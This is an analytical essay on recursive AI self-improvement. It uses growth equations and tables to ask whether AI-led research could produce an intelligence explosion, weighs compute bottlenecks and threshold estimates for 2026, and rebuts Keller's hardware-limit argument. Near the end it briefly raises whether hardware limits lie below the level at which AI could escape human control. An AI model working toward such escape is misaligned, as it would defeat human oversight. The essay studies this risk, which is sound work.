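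Still, the finding bears on how much progress would slow if investment dried up. The earlier estimate that progress would continue at 40% to 60% of its former pace assumed that algorithms would improve as fast as before. If their gains depend on ever larger training runs, progress would be slower than estimated.

If compute stopped growing, progress in AI software might not slow as much as the experiments suggest, because developers choose which methods to look for. Compute has been growing fast, so they have had good reason to develop methods that work well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that with fixed compute, developers would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do.

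### When AI does the research

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research, but Good's intelligence explosion depends on what happens when software does it.

Write *A* for the efficiency of AI software and *R* for research effort. A common model, which Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, resembles the earlier equation for transistor counts:

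$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

As before, the left side is the growth rate and *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. The new exponent, *λ*, measures the return to effort, and would be 1 if twice the researchers made twice the progress. Now suppose that AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in step with *A* and the growth rate becomes

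$$k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Everything depends on whether *λ* is larger than *β*. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and that its initial growth rate would double it in a year:

| *λ* | *β* | Growth rate at *A* = 100, compared with the start | Years to reach 100 | Further years to reach 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 times | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | one tenth | 26 | 260 |

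In this equation, software has no ceiling whether *λ* is above or below *β*. With *λ* above *β*, the equation reaches infinity after 2.9 years, which only means that it stops being a sensible description before then. With *λ* below *β*, progress slows down even though AI does all of its own research. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an explosion, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

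According to Epoch AI, estimates of *λ*/*β* fall on both sides of 1, so they don't show which case applies. Many of them rely on the threefold rate of algorithmic progress. Using a tenfold rate instead would roughly double those estimates and make an explosion look more likely. But if part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, the estimates overstate the effect of research effort, and an explosion looks less likely.

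A ceiling on software would eventually end such a feedback loop. In Burtsev's model, an improvement amplifies itself as long as the feedback it creates is stronger than the increase in difficulty. In his main example, the difficulty term is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit of current methods and 10 at 80% of the way. If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, improvements amplify themselves until 60% of the way and then die down. A new method could move the limit and restart the process.

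Burtsev's model also limits the rate of progress, because an improvement speeds up research only after developers have built it into a new AI model. If the feedback is twice the difficulty and a new AI model takes six months, the extra progress can at most double every six months, no matter how many AI researchers are at work.

### How fixed compute holds back the loop

AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that research effort depends on both software, *A*, and the compute available for experiments, *K*:

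$$R = \frac{1}{0.5/A + 0.5/K}$$

Both start at 1, so *R* is 1 too. If *K* stays there while *A* increases without limit, the first term in the denominator vanishes and *R* approaches 2. The table uses the values that led to an explosion above, *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.5:

| *A* | Research effort, *R* | Growth rate of *A*, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.57 |
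| 100 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 2 | approaches 0 |

Fixed compute limits research effort, so growth slows from the start. Software keeps improving without reaching a ceiling, but more and more slowly.

This result depends on the formula's assumption that software is a poor substitute for experiments. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula for research output gives computing a weight of only 0.2. If AI replaced human researchers and *K* stayed fixed, *R* would grow as *A*^0.8, so a hundredfold improvement in software would raise research effort 40-fold and growth would still explode. But their weight comes from research organisations in general, whereas hardware made up 47% to 67% of the cost of developing leading AI models. With a weight of 0.6, research effort would rise only about sixfold and growth would slow again.

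Experience at AI companies suggests that software progress depends strongly on compute. OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research compute on work other than final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped train its GPT-4.5 model, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, argues that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. AI systems doing research would themselves need compute to run, leaving less for their experiments.

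There are also good reasons to doubt that the dependence is so strict. With more efficient algorithms, experiments of a given kind need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments, and might learn from a small one what others learn from a large one. Improving the exercises used in later training may take less compute than testing a new type of network.

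Giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress would decide this, but nobody has yet run that experiment. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer the answer from how AI companies responded to changes in wages and chip prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Companies have never had a huge surplus of capable researchers and a fixed stock of chips, so their past behaviour may be a poor guide to what would happen if they did.

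Labour could be the scarce input instead if AI remains bad at some part of the job. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI improves only one. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with finding new types of network. They call the likely result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up only until the part AI hasn't improved makes up most of the cost.

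### Measuring the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI is to an acceleration that would sustain itself without more compute or staff. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled every year
- the gain in research effort from a more capable model, which is the least certain
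- the gain in capability from more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5

The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower still. But they also expect each new point to add more than the last, so an average over the period may understate the feedback today.

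The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Anson Ho guesses, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 7%, and AI would already have passed it. If research effort has grown faster than threefold, the threshold is higher. That is quite possible, since OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

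Other evidence from inside the companies shows AI doing more of the research:

- Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.
- In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April. Claude models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
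- Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a programming tool, merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

None of these figures measures how much faster the models improve. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the pace has doubled, and Naam doubts that the gains on benchmarks carry over fully to real work. If he is right, AI can take over a large share of the research without speeding up progress nearly as much, perhaps because it takes over the easier parts first.

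An optimisation test gives that explanation some support. METR researchers compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement by people cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but found almost no more after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer models may do better.

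### Keller's step from hardware to software

Keller correctly describes AI as software that exists inside computers, so it can't perform more operations than its hardware allows. But how much a program achieves also depends on what it does with each operation, and a limit on transistors doesn't affect that.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, played at grandmaster level and won a tournament in Buenos Aires while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Deep Blue's speed was therefore about 10,000 times what grandmaster chess required.

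Keller also sees no major leap in fifty years of AI software. The transformer is hard to reconcile with that view, because even small experiments showed that it had a clear advantage over its predecessor and that this advantage grew with scale.

To reach his conclusion, Keller would have to show that the computer's limits lie below the level at which AI could escape human control. That is difficult because an H100 already performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, and data centres contain hundreds of thousands of these chips. If that estimate is even roughly right, the gap between current AI and human ability is mostly due to software and training.

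The best support for Keller comes from work by Gundlach and colleagues, which predates his essay but isn't part of his argument. If the most valuable algorithms pay off only on larger and larger computers, software depends on hardware to keep up its rate of improvement as well as to run, and a slowdown in building data centres would slow both.
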